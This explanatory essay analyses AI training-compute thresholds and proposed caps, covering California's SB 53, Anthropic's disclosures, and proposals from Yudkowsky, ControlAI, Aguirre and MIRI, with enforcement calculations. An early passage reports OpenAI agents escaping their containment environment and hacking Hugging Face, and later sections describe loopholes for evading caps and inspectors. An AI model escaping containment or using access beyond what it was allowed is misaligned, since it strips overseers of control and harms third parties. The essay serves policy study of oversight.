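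The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that DeepSeek's models were below SB 53's compute threshold. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in tests that these models were much easier to hijack or trick into misbehaving than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 doesn't count models below the threshold as frontier models, and developers don't have to report incidents that involve only those models, as LexBlog notes.

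In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blames the gap in SB 53 on its compute threshold. If he is right, OpenAI's model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and would also have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold. A lower threshold alone might not have made OpenAI report the hack, because SB 53 counts a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

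On 18 November 2026, ahead of the report due in 2027, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that a state agency had developed with four outside experts. Under these recommendations, California would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of the main recommendations in the announcement is a new compute threshold. Standards for all AI companies would make the exact threshold less important.

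### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took much less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributes a large part of the recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

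AI companies usually keep such figures secret from competitors. Anthropic published its own in connection with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by its chief science officer on whether companies could base common limits on how well their models predict text.

The disclosure doesn't name the models or give a number for any of them, and "most" allows for exceptions among the largest. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus were below 10^26, while Mythos and Fable, the largest models, were probably above it. According to the same discussion, McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. This makes them more informative, because SB 53 also counts post-training, and a low figure for pre-training alone could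 have left out a lot of later computing.

Since 2023, higher spending and cheaper chips have brought more models above the 10^26 threshold, while better algorithms have allowed Anthropic to build leading models below it. Raising the threshold would limit the growing number of models above it but exempt even more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would have the opposite effects.

### The dispute over 10^25

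Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish says this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models are probably between the two thresholds. Anthropic presumably already has duties for these models in Europe, where the threshold has always been 10^25.

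The lower threshold also appears in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to stop a dangerous model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Safety advocates objected strongly to this requirement and to the lack of standards for the independent evaluators. Lowering the threshold makes such a law cover more models, but doesn't bring it closer to a cap on training compute.

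Sacks attacked the bill from the opposite side. His post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another letter asking Congress for federal rules. Sacks replied the same day. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and that rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small firms.

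McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were less than ten times above the proposed threshold. A developer just above 10^25 operations may still be far behind the frontier, but the operation count alone no longer shows this.

The worry about small firms is better founded, though it applies more to the future than to the present. Few small companies can pay for a training run of 10^25 operations today, but many more will be able to in five years. Kumar and Manning forecast that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. That would add to the burden, but by much less than the tenfold difference in compute suggests.

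A revenue test would address most of Sacks's objection. If the threshold were 10^25 and the heavier duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the state would learn about the leading developers' efficient models and require little of startups. McCandlish's description of the proposal as one for large developers suggests a similar approach. For a reporting threshold, this combination seems better than keeping 10^26, because including a harmless model would mainly mean some paperwork for a company large enough to handle it.

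The lower threshold would also become outdated. A tenfold reduction makes up for about two years of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and for only one year if it improves tenfold. At the threefold rate, now that more than three years have passed since Biden's order, a threshold would have to be about 3 × 10^24 to cover the same capabilities as 10^26 did in October 2023. That is just below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

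### What a cap at 10^26 would have allowed

If Biden's 2023 order had forbidden training runs above 10^26 operations, it would have looked cautious. Developers could still have used several times the compute of GPT-4, the leading model of the day and the first above 10^25. By 2026 the cap would have blocked the largest runs, but Anthropic could legally have trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

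Those models don't show the most a developer could achieve under such a cap, because Anthropic was free to exceed 10^26 operations and apparently sometimes did. Under a cap, it would have had a strong reason to put its best researchers on a single model and train it with as much compute as the cap allowed.

However, the smaller models of 2026 may have benefited from larger ones, through distillation or research done by the larger models. In that case, the small model's total excludes the computing behind the large one, except for the production of training data where a law counts that. A cap in force since 2023 would have prevented the larger models, so progress below the cap might have been slower. The disclosure does not show how much slower.

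The safe assumption for anyone setting a cap now is that 10^26 operations are enough to build a leading model with current methods. A cap at that level would mostly save the leading developers money, and their best efficient models, which each cost under $100 million in computing, would stay legal. The backslashN discussion argues that this also affects international agreements. Some proposals would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 operations, inspectors would have many more clusters to watch.

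## Early proposals for a worldwide cap, 2023 to early 2025

While EU and US lawmakers were settling on reporting thresholds, a few researchers and campaigners proposed worldwide caps. They disagreed about whether a cap should rise or fall once it was in force. Nearly all planned for better algorithms, but only some considered that chips would also get cheaper.

### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought this was far too little. His Time magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He proposed to set a ceiling on training compute and "move it downward over the coming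 years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms".

Yudkowsky did not give a number for the initial ceiling or say how fast it should fall, and the only reason he gave for lowering it was better algorithms. He was much more specific about enforcement, writing that governments should shut down all large clusters, track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In the online debate that followed, one commenter pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

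Airstrikes threaten large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. But as the cap falls, a few chips eventually become enough for an illegal run. No air force could find a target that small, so enforcement would depend mainly on records of who had bought which chips, and cheaper chips would mean more buyers to track.

### Caps set by an international body

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, made recommendations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November. They wanted governments to found a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only organisation in the world that would be allowed to try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. MAGIC would cap training compute for everyone else, starting at 10^24 operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT.

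MAGIC would also update the cap, because new algorithms and techniques make models more powerful with the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. Miotti and Wasil write that AGI could appear outside MAGIC if the cap is too low, but they must mean too high. Their only comment on hardware prices is that governments have a good opportunity to act because computing is "still expensive and physically concentrated". The word "still" suggests that they expected this to change, but they propose no adjustment for it.

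Supporters of the cap expected enforcement to be fairly easy at first, since only a few data centres could train the most advanced models and the chips differed from those in consumer products. Under their plan, the United States or Britain would start with a national cap, and most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit. Countries that stayed out would face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips. Regulators would hold regular drills to check that they could stop a training run quickly.

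MAGIC's exemption could weaken the cap. MAGIC's researchers would work on larger models than anyone else could legally train, so they would probably discover better algorithms. If those algorithms leaked, developers everywhere could use them to train models stronger than the previous best legal ones without exceeding the cap.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains the treaty text that Miotti and Wasil drafted together. The treaty sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 operations, above which nobody may develop or use a model, and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21, above which developers must follow safety rules such as outside audits. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

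The treaty's summary says that both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time due to improvements in algorithms". The article itself recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute as algorithms improve, but it says only that the thresholds "will be updated over time" and doesn't oblige the members to lower them. It also doesn't specify how many members must agree to a change. If they couldn't agree, the cap would stay at 10^24 while the best model allowed under it improved.

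An international agency would eventually take over adjusting both numbers. It could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. But the treaty commits its members only to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency.

The treaty does not list cheaper hardware as a reason to revise its thresholds, though falling prices would soon affect the lower one. At the prices used above, a run of 10^21 operations costs about $830 in late 2026. By 2036 it would cost $60 even if price-performance improved only 1.3-fold a year, so governments would have to apply safety rules to training runs that a student could pay for.

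The treaty also requires governments to report large concentrations of "advanced hardware", which it defines as powerful chips that developers can use to build models above the Danger Threshold. A single H100 running at half its rated 8-bit speed performs 10^21 operations in 12 days. More ordinary chips will fit this definition as they get faster, and lowering the threshold would add still more.

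The treaty's definition of a floating-point operation could also leave a serious gap. It specifies a 32-bit operation, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the treaty has no rule for converting between formats. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern training run.

Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, published a more detailed plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024). Its first phase is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and its second would create international institutions to keep the restrictions in place. National regulators would license advanced AI and could shut down training runs. In a separate policy brief, ControlAI proposes requiring a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations. To get one, developers would have to present detailed plans to reduce the risks. This threshold is not a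 cap, because developers could legally exceed it with the regulator's approval.

Over twenty years, the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations would fall from $8.3 million to $44,000 if price-performance grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, and to less than $3,000 if it grew by a factor of 1.49. By then, a regulator could face a very large number of licence applications, and many people could afford to train without a licence.

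ControlAI's plan also addresses algorithms directly by prohibiting AI systems from improving other AI systems. The ban covers systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, but not code that people write themselves. A commenter objected that the rule would still be onerous because nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, come from such optimisation. Another thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop algorithmic progress. The recent experiments by Chen and colleagues support the second criticism, since their AI agents found more efficient training methods with one A100 per search.

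### Aguirre's limits on size and speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, called for an indefinite hard limit on training compute and another on how fast a model may run in *Close the Gates* (2023, revised 2024). *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes a training limit of 10^27 operations in total and a speed limit of 10^20 operations a second, both "adjustable as appropriate".

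The first number was a thousand times the cap in Miotti and Wasil's treaty and larger than any training run at the time. Aguirre intended it to stop superintelligence and relied on strict liability and licensing for weaker but still dangerous systems. The leading developers soon caught up with it. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a single site in Abilene, Texas, would have enough Blackwell chips in 2026 for a run of about 4 × 10^27 operations.

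A high cap is easier to police than a low one. Under the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, any cluster capable of 10^18 operations a second, roughly a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep running. A cluster just below that speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^27 operations, but only 12 days to perform 10^24. Someone who wanted to break Aguirre's cap would therefore have to hide a very large cluster or combine many small ones. However, a high cap also lets developers legally build much more powerful models.

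The speed limit applies to models in use, which a training cap does not cover. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second to process text as fast as a person. At 10^20 operations a second, such a system could work 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as a person, or run as that many copies working together at human speed. The limit would prevent developers from compensating for a smaller model by running it with far more computing power. It would also restrict large teams of AI agents doing research, including research into better algorithms.

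Aguirre counts all the computation that could have changed a given output, so copies of a model count together only if they influence one another. A thousand agents that exchange results share one limit, but each has its own if they work on unrelated tasks and never communicate. A company could therefore still serve millions of separate customers.

This counting rule also makes the first limit stricter than an ordinary training cap. The total includes compute used for preparing the data, fine-tuning and running the model, but not for discarded trial models. When developers train a small model on a larger one's output, the total also includes the larger model's training. The efficient Claude models of 2026 could have much higher totals under Aguirre's rule than under California's if they learned from larger models.

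Aguirre discusses cheaper hardware more openly than Yudkowsky or Miotti and Wasil. He warns that "training and operation compute caps will become harder to maintain as hardware becomes cheaper". He cites a study that found the cost of a given level of performance falling by about 30% a year, and adds that the amount of hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small". The monitoring system would then have to cover ever smaller clusters, and perhaps individual chips. Aguirre also notes that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that a compute limit wouldn't be useful for long if the most capable AI systems improved as quickly.

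Under Aguirre's proposal, an international agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if it had something like a proof of safety. Aguirre argues that cheaper chips make enforcement harder but are not a reason to raise the cap.

Aguirre expected enforcement to rely on ordinary legal restrictions, backed by the hardware's terms of use and by controls built into the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working when its licence ran out. Only a handful of companies would have to cooperate, because one firm, ASML, makes the machines that print advanced chips and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. The American government would begin by telling companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 operations, and would then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries.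 He thought this would provide valuable time, although control would get harder over the following decade.

### A limit that grows by 58% a year

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023), a forum post, proposed a limit on the size of training runs that would rise by 0.2 OOMs a year until 2050. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so the limit would rise by about 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58). At the time, the largest training runs were growing about threefold each year. Starting from 10^24 operations in 2022, the limit would reach 10^25 in 2027 and 4 × 10^29 in 2050. A training run as large as GPT-4's, estimated at 2.8 × 10^25 operations, would not have been allowed until March 2029.

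The proposal took as its model the Paris climate agreement's target of keeping global warming below 2°C. The post left out any means of enforcement so that people who favoured different policies could support the same target. It also tied the starting level to January 2022, because a limit based on the date of an agreement would reward those who delayed the negotiations. A critic replied that companies without a model like GPT-4 would never agree to stay in second place until 2029.

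The post compared its target with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and with other hardware trends, and concluded that the limit would rise faster than hardware improved. This also holds for both of the usual estimates of improvement in hardware price-performance, 1.3 and 1.49 times a year. The largest permitted run would cost 22% more each year at the slower rate and 6% more at the faster one. The table starts from the price of computing in late 2026.

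| Year | Largest permitted run | Cost if price-performance grows 1.3 times a year | Cost if it grows 1.49 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |
| 2031 | 6.3 × 10^25 | $14 million | $7.1 million |
| 2036 | 6.3 × 10^26 | $38 million | $9.7 million |

Breaking this limit would get more expensive over time, whereas breaking a fixed or falling cap gets cheaper. At the faster estimate of hardware improvement, though, the cost would rise only slowly. Epoch AI's confidence interval for that estimate reaches 66% a year, and at that rate the cost would slowly fall.

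A commenter gave another reason for the limit to rise slightly faster than hardware improves. If it rose more slowly, unused capacity to train larger models, called an overhang, would build up, and someone could use it to rush ahead of everyone else. A limit that rose slightly faster would gradually reduce the overhang.

All this assumes that regulators count operations without adjustment. The post suggests counting the "effective training footprint" instead, which adjusts for major algorithmic innovations. If a new method halves the number of operations needed for a given performance, every operation in a run that uses it counts double. If regulators adjusted for all algorithmic progress and efficiency tripled every year, the limit in actual operations would fall by a factor of 1.9 a year, and the cost of breaking it by a factor of about 2.5. If efficiency instead grew by a factor of 1.57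 a year, the much slower rate that Patel and Han measured, the limit in actual operations would hardly change.

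## The 2025 draft agreement with a cap of 10^24 operations

The limit of 10^24 operations used as the example in the ten-year calculations above comes from MIRI, which has drafted the most detailed cap so far. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full text in November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles describe a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI models. The drafters accept that the political will for this is missing, though MIRI's *Summary* suggests that a crisis or a near miss could change that quickly.

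Yudkowsky, Miotti and Wasil proposed caps that would fall as algorithms improved. MIRI's draft also allows for this, but it relies mainly on stopping the research that would make the cap obsolete, so that the cap can stay roughly where it is.

### The limits

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
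| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations | Forbidden |

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer's government has to give the coalition's technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body can then ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also let activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, exceed the cap.

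The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exceed the cap. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many had published the parameters. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but the drafters hope to stop anyone from improving them much.

This limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, which may leave a gap. A developer could try to improve an old model through many successive runs just under 10^22 operations, none of which would need approval. Regulators could argue that these count as one run, because the draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. Negotiators would do better to settle in advance whether they do.

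### The counting rule

Under the draft, a run's size is either its total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The draft doesn't explain how to convert one format into another. If the conversion is proportional to length, as in American export rules for chips, then a run of N operations on numbers b bits long counts as

N × max(1, b ÷ 16).

A run of 10^24 8-bit operations is equivalent to 5 × 10^23 16-bit operations, but it counts as 10^24 because the higher figure applies. The same number of 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10^24, which exceeds the cap. Using shorter numbers therefore never reduces the count below the actual number of operations. Miotti's treaty uses a 32-bit definition, so it could exclude most modern training. MIRI's rule refers to mathematical operations in whatever format the developer uses, so it probably covers training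 with integers.

The rule does not account for the savings from training with lower-precision numbers. If 4-bit training becomes practical, the cost of the largest legal training run could halve again without any new chip.

### A cap below existing models

Several models near the state of the art had already passed 10^24 operations when the drafters chose that cap. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI estimated that a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. It didn't consider any of these models dangerous in the relevant sense but still wanted a lower limit.

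MIRI's main reason is that nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It also thought the best models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

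The other reason is that MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^24 operations after two years would match a run of 9 × 10^24 with 2025 algorithms, which is about three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the 16-fold annual rate that Scher later measured as a median, it would match a run of 2.6 × 10^26, which is above California's reporting threshold. MIRI's margin is therefore reasonable if efficiency triples each year but far too small at the faster rate. More than a year has already passed since publication.

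The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. That treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's draft has no such requirement, so the large models of 2025 could stay in use, and developers could use their output to train smaller ones unless the technical body forbids it.

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on MIRI's numbers pointed out that the cap is far below the thresholds in European and Californian law and warned that this might provoke resistance to the proposal. The same commenter thought that recent moves to weaken those laws could instead make people want a stricter halt. Those laws let developers train above the thresholds if they fulfil duties such as testing and reporting, so the comparison with the cap is weaker than it looks. Another commenter thought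 it possible that 10^20 operations, about 27 hours on one H100, are enough for a superintelligence. Nobody could enforce a cap that low, so this commenter thought governments need a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing one.

MIRI admits that a higher cap would be easier to monitor, since a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, but the team decided not to give this much weight. Aguirre made the opposite choice and proposed a limit of 10^27 operations. MIRI's cap makes enforcement harder for very little extra safety if dangerous models need far more than 10^24 operations, but if they need only slightly more, Aguirre's limit would allow developers to train them.

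### Who can change the numbers

The technical body proposes changes to the limits. It can test any model that developers train under the agreement, and the results are supposed to show whether the limits are still right. An Executive Council sits above the technical body, and its only members at first are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

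The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. For example, if researchers discovered a method as valuable as the transformer, the Director-General could lower the cap by a factor of 7.2, to 1.4 × 10^23 operations, the same day. Thirty days later, either country could force it back up to 10^24. The draft doesn't make clear whether the Director-General could then issue a second emergency order.

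Either country can block a change to the cap, because changes need consensus. The drafters believe this protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it, and it does stop either country from raising the cap alone. But either country can also block a reduction, and while algorithms improve, an unchanged cap permits stronger models every year. A government that wants looser rules can therefore get them by refusing to lower the cap. A government that wants to keep the rules equally strict has to persuade its rival to accept repeated reductions, and the rival is most likely to refuse when its own companies have found the better algorithm.

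The emergency power is better suited to lowering the cap than raising it, since it is hard to see how failing to raise the cap could be an urgent security risk. It does little against steady progress, because a threefold improvement per year amounts to only about 9% over thirty days. It is more useful against a sudden advance, if the two governments agree within those thirty days on what to do next.

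Approving individual runs gives each country much more power to be strict. An American or Chinese inspector can withhold approval from any run above 10^22 operations, anywhere in the coalition. Either government could therefore impose a cap of 10^22 in practice, without a vote or a change to the text. Its rival could retaliate by refusing runs too, which might halt all medium-sized training, though neither had planned it. Both countries must agree to relax the rules for a particular project, because either can veto an exemption.

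So the procedure makes it easy to stop a training run above 10^22 operations but hard to change the law. Lowering the cap below 10^22 would need the agreement of both governments, and the cap would soon have to be that low if nothing slowed algorithmic progress.

### Four years to the monitoring line

Suppose governments adopted the limits but left research alone, and lowered the cap by a factor of three each year to keep the best legal model at the same level. The cap would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in

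log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

The cap would then have reached 10^22 operations, the threshold below which training runs need no approval. Every legal run would be unmonitored, and inspectors would have no medium-sized models left to test for signs of progress. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, which costs about $8,300 at late November 2026 rental prices.

The date depends heavily on the rate. At 1.57 times a year, the slowest estimate above, the cap would take ten years to fall that far. At ten times a year it would take two years, and at Scher's weighted average of 60 times a year, just over one.

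Even if the cap stayed at 10^24, after the same 4.2 years anyone could use just under 10^22 operations to train a model as good as the best legal model at the start, without having to tell the authorities. If governments lowered the monitoring line along with the cap, keeping it at a hundredth of the cap, the line would fall to 10^20 operations, which one H100 can perform in 28 hours. MIRI chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross the line by accident, and many would at 10^20.

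### Restricting the research

The drafters argue for restricting research because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing, so progress would continue if a government limited only the computing. They expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually if efficiency keeps tripling. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They worry even more about a sudden advance, because it might come without warning, and about approaches to AI other than deep learning that might need very little computing.

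The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training across many scattered clusters, or for getting around the limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

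Including chips in the restrictions matters for whether to move the cap. If the restrictions held both algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance constant, the capability of the best legal model and the cost of breaking the cap would also stay constant, and nobody would have to choose which of the two to keep constant. MIRI's draft is the only proposal discussed so far that tries to remove the causes of this conflict.

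Prices could still change without new designs. A ban on large training runs would free many chips for other uses, so the price of renting them might fall sharply. But the draft lets the Executive Council limit the production of AI chips, which would push prices up. The cost of breaking the cap would then depend more on supply and demand than on engineering.

### The list of approved techniques

A ban on research is hard to enforce directly, so the draft adds a check at the point where a violator would use the results. Any run above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on a list that the technical body maintains. The list covers everything that changes a model's parameters, including its design, the training algorithm, and how developers select or generate data and divide the work among chips. It doesn't cover prompting, which changes only the instructions a finished model receives.

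According to MIRI, the list would probably allow techniques from before the agreement and exclude later ones. Inspectors would only have to recognize that a technique is new, not judge how dangerous it is. Finding a new technique in the code would be evidence that somebody had done illegal research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the kind of violator that code inspections might catch. A group develops a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, then needs far more computing power to train a powerful model with it. Nearly all large clusters are supervised, so the group has to submit its code to inspectors. Software could do much of the checking without showing a company's secrets to a foreign official. A group that also trains its model on hidden chips avoids the check.

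Inspectors don't look at training runs below 10^22 operations. MIRI acknowledges that the agreement therefore rests on a second gamble, that illegal research won't make it possible to train a superintelligence with 10^22 operations. If some research continues, this gamble gets riskier over time, and inspectors wouldn't see the risk growing.

Existing techniques that only one company knows are also a problem for the list. If the technical body approved the most efficient company's methods and the others learned them, the cap would suddenly permit much stronger models almost everywhere. If the body left those methods off the list, the company would have to go back to worse ones and would have good reason to lobby against the agreement. The draft protects trade secrets from disclosure, but it also gives the American and Chinese governments everything the technical body learns. Distillation raises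 a similar problem, because it predates the agreement and would be on the list by default.

### How much progress would remain

Making the research illegal would discourage most people who now do it. Companies would stop paying for it, and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, cutting the effort to a tenth would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 12%. A hundredfold improvement would then take 42 years instead of 4.2, or 20 years if efficiency had been improving tenfold a year before the agreement. Progress would probably slow by less than the effort does, because researchers in competing companies now duplicate a lot of each other's work, and those who remained could concentrate on the best ideas. Even if the ban slowed progress only half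 as much, governments would still have about 20 years at the threefold rate if the effort fell to 10%, and decades if it fell to 5%.

The cap might still have to come down, but much more slowly. Barnett, one of the drafters, writes that governments must lower it if dangerous models become possible below it. The tests of medium-sized models are meant to show whether this has happened. A model stronger than its compute and approved techniques can explain would suggest that research is continuing somewhere.

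### Costs and objections

The drafters call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They concede that the agreement would give up useful AI, end America's lead and cost companies and investors money, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. Under the agreement, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse, because a successful superintelligence project might leave ten people or fewer in control of the technology. Scher adds that verification could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

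In the United States, a ban would also run into the constitution's protection of free speech. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points to a law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used this law against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, but the case ended before a higher court could rule. A later dispute over publishing encryption software didn't settle the question nationally either. A government could avoid some of these legal problems by first restricting the research it funds, as the United States did in 2014 when it stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. That would have little effect on AI companies, which pay for their own research.

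The research is also hard to define in advance. The transformer's inventors tested it on translation, which looks like the kind of application the draft encourages. An official who read their plan could easily have approved it. A rule broad enough to catch such work would cover much of computer science, and a narrower one would miss some of the most important advances. The draft leaves the technical body to set the boundary.

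The halt may also hinder safety research. It is supposed to give researchers time to learn how to control a superintelligence, but some of them need capable models to experiment on. An improvement that makes a model easier to train for a safety experiment may also make it easier to train for other purposes. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but either country could veto them.

Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Barnett's study of 36 innovations found that much useful research needs only a few chips, and a small secret team leaves little trace. Inspection is easier in other ways. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by the drafters' estimate, and far fewer are critical to the most advanced models. Ideas that help only in large training runs are also hard to test in secret. Of the 28 verification methods Scher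 examined, the most promising for detecting secret projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

These methods assume that people do the research. An AI system has no conscience to appeal to and no employment record, and a group that uses one for research needs few people who might reveal the work. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The draft lets people keep running existing models because in August 2025 the drafters didn't think those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is much weaker now that agents find better training methods on a single A100 chip and METR thinks AI has contributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace.

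Scher suggests that supervised data centres could run only approved models, or that software could scan what models are working on. For new models, governments could limit computer code to 5% of the training data. These measures would not affect copies of existing models on hidden chips. If governments signed the agreement today, they would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. The drafters had hoped to avoid controlling use by acting early.

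## Finding the clusters that could break a cap

Inspectors can approve or refuse a training run only if they know about the chips it will run on. MIRI's draft therefore limits the speed of unmonitored computers as well as the size of training runs. Anyone who owns a group of AI chips with a combined speed greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100s has to keep it in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition. Smaller groups can stay in offices, laboratories and homes. When chips get cheaper, this cluster limit slows violators just as much, but more people can afford a computer just below it. If governments lower the training cap to keep up with better algorithms, the cluster limit soon has to drop below the speed of a single chip.

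### How the two limits fit together

Scher and colleagues define the limit by total computing speed rather than number of chips, and measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of a single H100. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by a fast network, or work on a task together. Three standard servers in one building, each with eight H100s, exceed the limit, as does a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

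The cluster limit supports the training cap by making an unmonitored run slow. If C is the cap, S the rated speed of the largest unmonitored cluster and u its utilisation, the shortest time in which that cluster can reach the cap is

T = C ÷ (S × u).

The draft assumes that the cluster uses 8-bit arithmetic and runs at 50% utilisation. Sixteen H100s have a rated 8-bit speed of 3.2 × 10^16 operations a second, so at half that speed they reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

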